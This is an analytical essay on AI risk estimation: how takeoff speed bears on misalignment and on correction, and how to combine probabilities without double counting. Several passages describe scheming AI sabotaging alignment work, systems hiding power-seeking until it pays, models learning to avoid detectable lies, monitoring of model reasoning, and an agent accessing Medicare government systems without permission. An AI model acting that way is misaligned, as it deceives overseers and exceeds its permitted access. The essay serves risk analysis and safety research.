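Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks much alignment research is closer to biology or physics than to philosophy. Researchers can run an experiment and test their explanation of the result with a second experiment, both at the speed of computers. He would automate this experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, developers could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the AI's help.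 He also notes that difficulty checking AI's work would slow the automation of capability research, and therefore takeoff, though less where researchers have a clear metric to improve.

Carlsmith and his critics agree that someone must combine all the evidence into a judgment that a system is safe. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues consider this step one of the most likely places for a hidden mistake. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of their paper, thinks the companies' plans might work, but according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI surpasses human level.

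Scheming would make matters worse, since a scheming AI could hold back its best work or corrupt the results. Anthropic considers such sabotage worth addressing soon because the models that first automate much of AI research would also work on the first important alignment projects.

On the present evidence, automation is a good reason to shrink the 20-point rise in the second row of the table, especially if experiments can settle the remaining problems. It doesn't justify setting the rise to zero, which would require alignment research to speed up as much as capability research, come early enough, and be correct.

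### What would favor each view

METR's figure of about 1.9 measures how much faster capability is improving at one company. It would be useful to also measure whether alignment research there is keeping up. One way is to deliberately train models with hidden objectives and test whether auditors find them, as researchers have already done. If AI auditors kept finding the planted objectives as often in each new generation, while the generations came faster, that would support Shah. If they found them less often, or grew more confident while missing just as many, that would support Bowkis and colleagues. Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so failures to find them would be more informative than successes.

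If Shah's argument about training is right, models trained on short tasks will mostly chase short-term rewards. It would be strong evidence against the argument if a model trained only on week-long tasks secretly worked toward a goal months away. Evidence that such behavior depends on task length, and is no more common at developers who release models quickly, would be a reason to keep the effect of takeoff speed on the misalignment premise small.

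Companies could settle part of the question about haste by publishing how much compute they use for alignment and how long they test each model. If releases sped up and both figures fell relative to the capability gained, estimators would have a reason to raise the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system, even if alignment had become no harder.

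## When speed belongs in the correction premise

Suppose the misalignment premise is true, and companies are already using AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Takeoff speed can still affect the outcome, because someone has to notice and correct the problem before those systems become too capable to stop. An estimator can use the halve-the-time test again, this time holding the misaligned systems fixed.

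### How a fast takeoff could defeat correction

Carlsmith thinks people may well contain many early failures, even harmful ones such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. Each serious incident could then lead to wider changes, including product recalls, new laws, international agreements and stricter safety standards. He compares this with nuclear power, which the United States and other countries cut back after several high-profile accidents. But he thinks this process of correction could fail if capabilities rise very quickly, for three reasons.

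The simplest reason to count speed in the correction premise is that a faster takeoff leaves the world less time to learn from failures and act on them. If it takes six months to investigate an incident, agree on a remedy and put it in place, a four-year takeoff has room for eight consecutive rounds and a one-year takeoff has room for two. This would be true even if the systems were equally misaligned in both cases, so the effect belongs in the correction premise.

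A fast takeoff also brings more general upheaval. Officials might have to deal with a rogue AI system during mass unemployment and a military crisis, though Carlsmith doesn't discuss how such upheaval would hinder correction. He does describe how a misaligned system might behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power is too risky, then change course once other systems have disrupted society enough to make the attempt worthwhile. In both cases the misaligned system already exists, and the upheaval makes it harder to stop.

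Finally, the same lead in months gives a larger advantage in capability when AI is improving quickly. Suppose one group is six months ahead and capability, on some scale, doubles every year. The group's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every two months, they are eight times as capable. Carlsmith notes that the leader could be a misaligned AI system. Its rivals might be able to contain it if it were 1.4 times as capable as they are, but not if it were eight times as capable.

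The larger advantage could also help correction if the leader is a careful developer with well-aligned systems to use against a rogue one. The direction of this effect therefore depends on who is ahead. An estimator has to judge that assuming the misalignment premise is true, which makes the leader less likely to have well-aligned systems.

### How much warning shots help

Correction is easier if misaligned systems reveal their misalignment early. Carlsmith expects some warning shots, because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will stop them. For example, an AI agent might lie to people, break out of a test environment or access computers without permission. A fast takeoff leaves researchers and governments less time to act on such evidence.

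A fast takeoff rules out some responses before others. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, suggested to Carlsmith that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product. A company may still be able to switch off a model in an afternoon when there is no longer time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. But a recall works only while the company controls every copy of the model, and it leaves the underlying problem unsolved for the next model.

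Garfinkel also argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same way. Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic. Developers might treat only the symptom: if they penalize an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems get better at predicting which attempts to seek power will fail, and people could mistake this for progress on alignment. A system may learn how to avoid getting caught at about the same stage that it understands why power is useful. Systems might then misbehave openly for only a very short time, or never, even in a gradual takeoff.

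Even a clear warning may not stop everyone. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. Some AI developers may likewise carry on because they think the risk is small or the profit is worth it, which puts pressure on more cautious rivals. None of these obstacles requires a fast takeoff, so they are reasons not to set the probability of failure near zero in a slow one.

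### Shah's reliance on gradual takeoff

Rohin Shah has put more trust in gradual takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019 when he was a PhD student, he gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. This assumed no extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future. His main reason was that, in a gradual takeoff, AI would fail in smaller ways before it failed in extinction-level ways, and researchers would fix the cause instead of patching the symptom. As a precedent, he cited the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were unfair. He thought extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system trying to deceive them.

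The 90% covers every way of avoiding this kind of extinction, including never building a misaligned system. An estimator who read it as a 10% chance that correction fails would credit correction with safety that partly came from other sources. The figure would be even less suitable as an estimate of correction's success in a fast takeoff, since Shah's main reason for it was the belief that slow takeoff was much more likely than fast.

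In his more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah still expected people to see many problems coming. He thought there was a decent chance that an intelligence explosion would begin once AI could automate most AI research, and a decent chance that it would take five to ten years, depending on when one starts counting. He guessed it might be a decade before AI even matched human AI researchers.

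Those estimates date from December 2025, when Shah said that a capability score combining many benchmarks still showed steady progress, and that he would look for an acceleration in it as a sign of an explosion. METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic using an index of this kind, though researchers dispute how long it will last. This finding is a reason to give a gradual takeoff less probability than Shah did. It is little evidence about whether he is right that people would correct AI systems if takeoff were gradual, so an estimator should judge the two separately.

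### Losing control without an explosion

Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed Carlsmith's report at Open Philanthropy's request, argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that correction would be much easier than Carlsmith supposed. A misaligned AI would appear in a world full of other powerful actors and AI systems, which would keep it in check. He cited China and Amazon as powerful agents that competition and institutions already restrain. If an AI began to cause havoc, governments could intercept shipments of chips or destroy its data centers. He also thought society was usually too cautious about new technology, and gave the example of officials halting a Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

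Aschenbrenner saw two main exceptions. One was "foom", an explosive takeoff in which a single system outgrows everything that might restrain it. The other was long-lasting, correlated deception, in which many AI systems appear harmless for years, gain control of the economy and the armed forces, and then together turn on people. Deception aside, speed is extremely important on this view because correction would usually succeed in a gradual takeoff but could be hopeless in an explosive one.

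Carlsmith, whose replies appear in the text of Aschenbrenner's review, answered that people could lose power without any single system taking over. Humans compete with one another and no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a whole. Many misaligned systems could likewise keep one another in check and leave people with no power. For example, he imagined a world dominated by AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website.

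The systems wouldn't have to coordinate, either. If nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Carlsmith also thought Aschenbrenner was wrong to assume that people would reverse every seizure of power short of a world takeover. An AI that had copied itself onto the internet and was secretly making money might become a problem the world lived with.

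They disagreed mainly about whether people could remain competitive with misaligned systems. Carlsmith thought they could if they learned to align their own AI without making it much weaker or more expensive. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as cybersecurity, control of computing power and existing military strength. He told Aschenbrenner that these would be a temporary fix if they worked at all. He found some comfort in slower takeoffs with many actors, where he expected complicated bargaining between people and AI systems instead of a united AI bloc.

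The chimpanzee argument shows that correction can fail without an explosion, but not that speed is unimportant. A temporary advantage lasts longer when AI improves slowly, and people can use the extra months to look for a permanent solution. An estimator who agrees with Carlsmith should mainly raise the probability of failure in slow takeoffs, which narrows the gap between slow and fast takeoffs.

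### The range between harmful and unstoppable

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, doubted that people would get much chance to correct anything. For premise 4 to be true and premise 5 false, AI has to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. Soares thought few systems would fall in that range, and that AI might cross it in a weekend, because usefulness can jump while the quality of thinking rises smoothly. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could make progress on in the same time.

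Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered revising his probability for premise 5. He had used a similar argument against Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a frightening incident would lead to a moratorium. Carlsmith had argued that there might be few systems frightening enough to bring about a worldwide moratorium but too weak to take power.

The width of the range and the speed of takeoff together determine how long people have:

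time available = share of takeoff spent in the range × length of takeoff

If the range takes up a tenth of takeoff, people have about five months in a four-year takeoff and five weeks in a one-year takeoff. If it takes up a hundredth, they have about two weeks in the four-year takeoff and four days in the one-year takeoff. So if Soares is right, a slower takeoff may not help much, because two weeks is still too short for most responses. But people can act before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. For correction as a whole, the range starts with the first misbehavior that someone could detect, so it is wider than the one Soares described.

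He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He predicted that governments would not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19 caused trillions of dollars of damage. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the reaction would be far stronger and might include research bans and threats of military force. Much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power.

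### Response time against takeoff time

To set the correction probability, an estimator has to compare the time people have with the time they need. An incident in Australia shows how the second can add up. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into four government systems, including one connected to statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the following dates:

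| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The model gets in | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs | About 60 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| September 11 | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
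| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

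This was a minor incident by the standards of the correction premise. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). It also isn't clear that the model was seeking power. People would presumably act faster if an AI were doing serious damage, but only once they knew about it, and about 60 of the 96 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI found the activity during a review that followed a different incident, at the AI company Hugging Face in July. A system that was trying to hide might take longer to find.

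Suppose that people have a quarter of the takeoff in which to respond, and that the agency takes 96 days to ask its first question. In a four-year takeoff they have a year, so the delay leaves them almost nine months. In a one-year takeoff they have 91 days, which run out five days before the agency's first question.

AI could speed up some of these steps. Automatic monitoring might reduce 60 days to hours. Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies should treat their AI agents as untrusted insiders, give them only the permissions they need for a task, and have a monitor report suspicious behavior to human auditors. He called this work important but at a very early stage. One common kind of monitoring reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and his median guess was that this would remain useful for about four years. If it stops being useful because models become more capable, a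 fast takeoff would make that happen sooner.

Other steps may stay slow. In the extracts Wiblin published, Shah explains that a company can quickly change the filters around a model, but changing the model itself is much harder because one improvement can upset any of about a hundred other requirements. He also doubts that governance will speed up as much as AI research, partly because it takes different skills and the people who do it may not want to use AI. If AI makes takeoff four times as fast but only halves the time needed to respond, people are worse off than before.

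A response can also come in time and not work. The probability that correction fails is therefore:

P(too late) + P(in time) × P(response does not work, given that it is in time)

As an illustration, suppose the response comes too late in 20% of slow takeoffs and 60% of fast ones. The effect of speed then depends on how often timely responses fail:

| Timely responses that fail | Correction fails, slow takeoff | Correction fails, fast takeoff | Difference |
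|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 25% | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner would choose a row near the top, and someone who agrees with Carlsmith would choose a lower one. Even if they agreed about how long a response takes, they could disagree about how much speed matters. The table assumes that timely responses fail equally often at both speeds. They could fail more often in a fast takeoff, because of upheaval or because a misaligned leader has a larger advantage. If they fail 25% of the time in a slow takeoff and 50% in a fast one, the probabilities become 40% and 80%.

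Better evidence on response times would narrow these estimates. For each incident, companies could publish when the AI acted, when someone noticed, when the company told the people affected, and when it prevented a recurrence. But records of known incidents omit those nobody has found, so they make detection look faster than it is. Companies could correct for this by staging harmless incidents without telling their monitoring teams and counting how many the teams miss. Anyone making an estimate would still have to adjust the results for a world in which misaligned systems are already in use.

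## Combining the probabilities without omission or double counting

Takeoff speed can affect both how often misaligned systems come into use and how often correction fails. To allow for both effects, an estimator can work out the risk at each speed and then add the results:

risk = sum over all speeds of P(speed) × P(misaligned | speed) × P(correction fails | misaligned, speed)

The vertical bar means "given", "speed" is a band of default speed, and "misaligned" means that someone builds and uses misaligned systems.

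Suppose there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and a 70% chance of a slow one. The misalignment premise is true in 60% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones. Where it is true, correction fails in 80% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones. All these numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 possible futures, they give:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
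| Misaligned systems come into use | 180 | 210 | 390 |
| Correction fails too | 144 | 63 | 207 |

The formula gives the same answer:

(0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 14.4% + 6.3% = 20.7%

The estimator must still multiply this result by the probabilities of the other premises, such as that APS systems can be built, to get the probability of catastrophe. Routes that bypass these premises need a separate term. In one example from Sienicki and Sienicki, people gradually and permanently lose power without any civilization-scale catastrophe along the way. They object to using one multiplication for every route, because different routes depend on different factors. An estimator who adds a term for such a route should therefore reassess how speed affects it.

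### What separate averages leave out

Averaging each premise over both takeoff speeds before multiplying gives too low a probability here. The misalignment premise has an average probability of 39% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30%), and correction fails 45% of the time on average (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%). Multiplying these averages gives 17.55%, which is 3.15 percentage points below the correct figure of 20.7%.

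Multiplying the averages ignores the connection between the two premises. It is like drawing two futures at random, then taking the AI systems from one and the response to them from the other. In 42% of such draws, the two futures have different takeoff speeds, which produces a combination that no real future contains, such as misaligned systems from a fast takeoff and governments with as much time to respond as a slow one allows.

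The size of the error follows from a little algebra. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff. Let m₁ and c₁ be the probabilities of misalignment and failed correction in a fast takeoff, and m₂ and c₂ the same probabilities in a slow one. Then:

correct risk = p·m₁·c₁ + (1 − p)·m₂·c₂

product of averages = [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₂] × [p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂]

Multiplying out the second line and subtracting it from the first leaves:

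gap = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₂) × (c₁ − c₂)

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0315, or 3.15 percentage points. The gap disappears if the speed is certain, or if speed makes no difference to one of the premises. Someone who believes that speed affects only correction can therefore multiply the averages without error.

We can also find the mistake by calculating how likely a fast takeoff is when the misalignment premise is true. Misaligned systems come into use in 390 of the 1,000 futures, and 180 of those are fast takeoffs, so the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 30% to 46%. Correction then fails 53% of the time (46% × 80% + 54% × 30%), and 39% × 53% again gives 20.7%. The 45% was an average over all futures, including the 610 in which there was nothing to correct.

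People have made the same error where far more data was available. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a pediatrician who calculated the chance of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks, by squaring the chance of one, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths tend to run in families, possibly because of shared genes or surroundings, so a first death is evidence that the risk of a second is higher than usual.

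An estimator can also count this evidence twice. The first factor in the formula is the probability of a fast takeoff before considering misalignment, which is 30%. If the estimator instead enters 46%, the probability given misalignment, and still multiplies by the 60% and 30% for misalignment, the total is 27%. The 46% belongs only in the shorter calculation, where it helps raise the 45% to 53%.

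### When the gap is large, and when it reverses

A gap of 3.15 points on a risk of 20.7% may not seem worth the trouble, given how rough the inputs are. It matters much more if slow takeoffs are nearly safe. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of only 10%. The misalignment premise is true in 50% of fast takeoffs and 5% of slow ones, and correction then fails in 80% and 5%. The two methods give:

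- By speed: (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 4.2%
- By averages: 9.5% × 12.5% = 1.2%

The gap is still about three points, but the correct risk is now three and a half times the other figure. Nearly all the risk comes from a kind of future the estimator considers unlikely, and averaging mixes it with safe futures. Misalignment is strong evidence of a fast takeoff here, raising its probability from 10% to 53%.

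Averaging can also make the risk look too high. Alignment research might speed up more than capability research in an intelligence explosion, in which case fast takeoffs could produce fewer misaligned systems than slow ones. If the misalignment premise in the first example is instead true in 30% of fast takeoffs and 45% of slow ones, the correct risk is 16.7%, while the averages give 18.2%. The averages are too high because misalignment is now evidence of a slow takeoff, in which correction is more likely to work.

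The direction depends on the structure of the argument too. In the formula from *The Economics of p(doom)*, people are safe after an AI takeover only if the AI is both aligned and corrigible. Given a takeover:

P(doom) = 1 − P(aligned) × P(corrigible | aligned)

Suppose misalignment has the probabilities from the first example (60% in a fast takeoff, 30% in a slow one), an aligned AI fails to be corrigible in 80% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones, and either failure is enough for catastrophe. Calculating the probability of catastrophe for each speed and then taking the weighted average gives 63.3%, whereas averaging each premise over the speeds first gives 66.45%. The gap is again 3.15 points, but in the opposite direction. A common cause such as takeoff speed makes the two failures tend to happen together, which raises the probability of catastrophe if it requires both failures and lowers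 it if it requires only one. So an estimator can't correct for a common cause just by raising the final number.

### Two effects of speed, or one effect counted twice

In the main example, speed changes both premises, which is legitimate if it affects them through different events. A fast takeoff might lead a developer to cut testing short, so that more misaligned systems come into use. It might also leave governments too little time to stop those systems. These effects have the same cause, but either could happen without the other.

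Double counting happens when a single effect changes the estimate in two places. For example, an estimator considering only fast takeoffs might start with 40% for the misalignment premise and 40% for failed correction, before allowing for speed. The estimator then realizes that companies will still be investigating one incident when a worse one happens, and raises failed correction to 60%. The risk is now 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%.

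Later the estimator returns to the misalignment premise and raises its probability from 40% to 60%, because a fast takeoff leaves "too little time to learn from mistakes". This increases the risk from 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If both premises refer to the same incidents and the same unfinished investigation, the additional 12 points have no basis. The error is easy to miss because the phrase sounds equally natural in both premises.

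The opposite error, counting the same chance of correction twice, makes the risk estimate too low. Suppose the misalignment premise has a probability of 50%, and people fail to act on a warning shot in time in 80% of the futures where it is true. The risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Suppose the estimator then adds the premise that nobody shuts the systems down, and gives it 80% because a warning shot might persuade someone to shut them down. But the 40% already includes only futures in which people failed to act on the warning shot in time. If the warning shot was the only thing that could have led to a shutdown, the new premise is certain in those futures, and the risk is still 40%. Multiplying by 80% again incorrectly lowers it to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%.

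If there were a second, separate warning shot, the figure should be below 100% but probably still above 80%, since people who did nothing about one warning are more likely to do nothing about the next. Carlsmith can likewise allow for correction in both premise 4 and premise 5, because one response comes before a trillion dollars of damage and the other after it.

### A written check

To avoid these errors, the estimator can write down each event through which takeoff speed affects the risk before changing any probability. The description should include who acts or fails to act, and when. The estimator then assigns each event to one premise. An event belongs in the misalignment premise if it helps bring a misaligned system into use, and in the correction premise if it allows a misaligned system already in use to remain in use.

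| Event in a fast takeoff | Premise |
|---|---|
| A developer tests a model for one week instead of five, and releases it with a fault that the longer test would have found | Misalignment |
| Researchers find the cause of a fault in a laboratory model, but only after the company has trained and released a successor with the same fault | Misalignment |
| A company discovers that its AI agent is stealing money, but the agent has already copied itself elsewhere | Correction |
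| Officials are still drafting a shutdown order when the systems become too capable to stop | Correction |
| A careful developer's systems are too far behind a rogue system to contain it | Correction |

"Too little time to learn from mistakes" fails this check because it doesn't name an event. It could refer to the researchers in the second row or the officials in the fourth, and the estimator has to say which. If it refers to both, the estimator needs two entries, with a separate reason for the size of each.

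Some events are hard to assign to one premise because AI systems come in generations. Suppose the faulty model in the second row had been in public use instead of in a laboratory. If the misalignment premise is that at least one misaligned system will come into use, that model has already made it true. Releasing a successor with the same fault is then a failure to fix an existing problem, so it counts under the correction premise. The estimator therefore has to define which systems the misalignment premise covers and keep to that definition.

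An estimator can also check for double counting by imagining that one event is removed and seeing what remains. In the main example, suppose a law forces developers to test as thoroughly in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and this lowers misalignment in fast takeoffs from 60% to 30%. Governments still have too little time, so correction still fails in 80% of fast takeoffs, and the total risk falls from 20.7% to 13.5%. If removing the event also removes the only reason for the 80%, the estimator has counted that event twice.

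The same list can reveal omissions. A premise may have different probabilities at the two speeds but no event to explain the difference, or an event may appear on the list without having changed any number. The check doesn't show whether the numbers are right, because an estimator could assign every event correctly and still badly misjudge how often developers would cut testing short.

### Is multiplying stages a fallacy?

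Some critics object to multiplying a series of probabilities in the first place. Yudkowsky introduced the term "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" when discussing a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

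Yudkowsky found three problems in this kind of reasoning:

- People fail to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier stages. Silver was probably picturing the weak candidate of August 2015, when he should have pictured someone who had just won four times. Even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the result, so they treat some stages as necessary when they are not.
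- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long list gives a small product whatever the subject.

The last two stages of Silver's forecast, collecting enough delegates and winning at the convention, also resemble the obstacle counted twice. According to the wiki article *multiple stage fallacy*, Trump collected so many delegates that there was no convention fight. A candidate with that many delegates was close to certain to win at the convention, so giving that stage another 50% halved the forecast for no good reason.

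Yudkowsky advised against using the method at all. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics organization going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also thought simulating a revived brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He knew of no other route to success likely enough to matter.

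Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine having learned that several surprising things are true, but he thought that breaking a problem into steps usually helps. He said that businesses predict what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, much better by estimating each step than by guessing the overall rate. This is encouraging, but a business can count how many people complete each step and correct its numbers, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe.

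A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a problem that Kaufman's conditional wording might not solve. If a frozen person did make it through the early steps, one explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds at most of the later steps. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of this explanation, which was not among his steps. If none of the premises in an estimate of AI risk mentions takeoff speed, the estimator can likewise overlook its effect on several of them.

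Soares criticized Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step, their answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps. That gives about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own quick estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he too had not conditioned each step strongly enough on the earlier ones. Carlsmith's two versions both gave about 5%, which doesn't fit the pattern of estimates falling as steps are added, though this is only a modest check.

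Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do depend on several separate things, such as a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He added that if some factor makes an argument's premises true together, a good argument should state that factor as a separate premise and allow for futures in which it is absent. His candidates included a "fast/concentrated take-off" and a civilization that generally handles problems badly.

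The formula at the start of this section accounts for speed by giving fast and slow takeoffs separate terms. This makes conditioning easier, because the estimator can picture a fast takeoff directly instead of inferring it from the fact that misaligned systems are in use. But speed is only one of the factors that Carlsmith suggests could link the premises, and others can still link them within the fast or slow case.

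Suppose institutions are competent in half of the 300 fast takeoffs in the first table. Misaligned systems come into use in 40% of those futures, and correction then fails 60% of the time. In the other half the figures are 80% and 90%:

| Fast takeoffs | Futures | Misaligned systems come into use | Correction fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent institutions | 150 | 60 | 36 |
| Incompetent institutions | 150 | 120 | 108 |
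| Total | 300 | 180 | 144 |

Correction fails in 144 of the 180 futures with misaligned systems, which is the 80% used earlier. Someone who considered a typical fast takeoff, and forgot that misalignment is evidence of incompetence, would average 60% and 90% and get 75%. The last factor in the formula is therefore conditional on both misalignment and speed.

The estimator could also give competence its own terms at each speed, but that would raise the number of judgments from five to eleven. The extra work is worthwhile only for a factor that is uncertain and strongly affects both premises, since otherwise the gap is small.

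None of these replies removes people's tendency to choose middling numbers, and that tendency doesn't always lower the estimated risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability. Soares showed how to make survival look unlikely by requiring at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of having all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without having all three, so the argument depends mainly on whether they are all necessary.

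The chain rule is correct for any number of stages, so the error comes from the probabilities people put into it. I think Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method goes too far. He supports it with two examples, one of them disputed, and guessing the final probability directly can hide the same mistakes. His criticism is still a good reason to distrust a low probability that comes from multiplying many stages, especially if the later probabilities are no more extreme than the earlier ones.

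### A disputed case of crediting safeguards twice

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has accused a published estimate of this kind of double counting. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, and put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 2.6%. The estimate lists five things that could prevent it:

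| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| A warning shot leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The figures in the last column multiply to 2.6%. The blogger had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed.

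Harms answered that stating this assumption isn't enough, because some of the reasons given for later safeguards had already failed at earlier stages. For example, the blogger was optimistic about better alignment methods partly because reinforcement learning could be used to direct an AI's drives. But ordinary training already includes reinforcement learning, and by the third row that training hasn't worked. A global ban also appears twice, first as a reason nobody might build superintelligence and then as the result of a warning shot.

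A reason that appears twice in the text has not necessarily affected both numbers. The blogger might have meant that a more careful use of the same technique could succeed where routine use had failed. And a ban passed before anyone builds a dangerous system is a different event from one passed in response to an attack. But if the repeated reasons did affect both numbers, the error could be substantial. For example, if removing them lowered the third safeguard's probability of success from 70% to 50% and the fourth's from 60% to 40%, the risk would rise from 2.6% to 6.5%.

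Harms suggested merging the two alignment stages and giving the result a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged, because if the first safeguard fails 30% of the time and the second fails in 30% of those cases, both fail 9% of the time. Merging helps only if the estimator then decides that 91% is too high for all alignment methods together.

Harms would reduce the list to two stages: whether people build superintelligence, which a warning shot might prevent, and whether things turn out fine if they do. This removes much of the risk of double counting, but it makes the effect of takeoff speed harder to judge. Ordinary training may work about equally well at any speed, whereas researchers need time to invent better methods and governments need time to act on a warning. If one probability covers both training and new methods, an estimator who comes to expect a faster takeoff can't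 tell how much to change it.

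## Testing how far the result depends on where speed is placed

Moving takeoff speed from one premise to another can't change the total risk if every conditional probability is right, because "misaligned systems come into use and correction fails" is a single event with only one probability. In the earlier invented example, that probability was 20.7% whether the estimator calculated the risk at each speed or used a single figure of 53% for failed correction given misalignment.

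Placement matters in practice because people who judge the premises separately often get a conditional probability wrong, which changes the total. Even an estimator with a correct total can't work out from that total alone how much to revise it when new evidence about speed appears.

### How the estimate responds to news

Suppose three estimators all use the example's 30% chance of a fast takeoff but apply speed to different premises. The first applies it to both. The second lets the chance of misalignment vary with speed (60% if fast, 30% if slow) but puts the chance of failed correction at 53% either way. The third puts the chance of misalignment at 39% either way and lets the chance of failed correction vary (80% if fast, 30% if slow).

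| Where speed counts | Risk if takeoff is fast | Risk if takeoff is slow | Total, 30% chance of fast | Total, 60% chance of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 48% | 9% | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| Misalignment only | 32% | 16% | 20.7% | 25.5% |
| Correction only | 31% | 12% | 17.6% | 23.4% |

The second estimator's total is right today, but it would be 16 points too low if takeoff proved fast and 7 points too high if it proved slow. The third estimator's total is already too low because it doesn't account for misalignment being evidence of a fast takeoff.

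The last column shows what happens when a new forecast doubles the chance of a fast takeoff without settling the matter. The general rule is:

change in risk = change in P(fast) × (risk if fast − risk if slow)

The difference in brackets is 39 points for the first estimator, 16 for the second and about 20 for the third, so the first should react at least twice as strongly to the same forecast. The first estimator's difference is larger because the two effects multiply. Going from a slow takeoff to a fast one doubles the probability of misalignment and multiplies the probability of failed correction by 2⅔, so the risk becomes 5⅓ times as large. An estimator who leaves out one effect sees the risk multiply by only 2 or 2⅔, and would also undervalue anything that slows takeoff. A chip shortage that turned a fast takeoff into a slow one would cut the risk by 39 points, but the second estimator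 would count a reduction of only 16.

The 48% applies if we learn only that takeoff will be fast. If takeoff is fast because AI has automated research, the 60% for misalignment may be too high, because that automation may speed up alignment work too.

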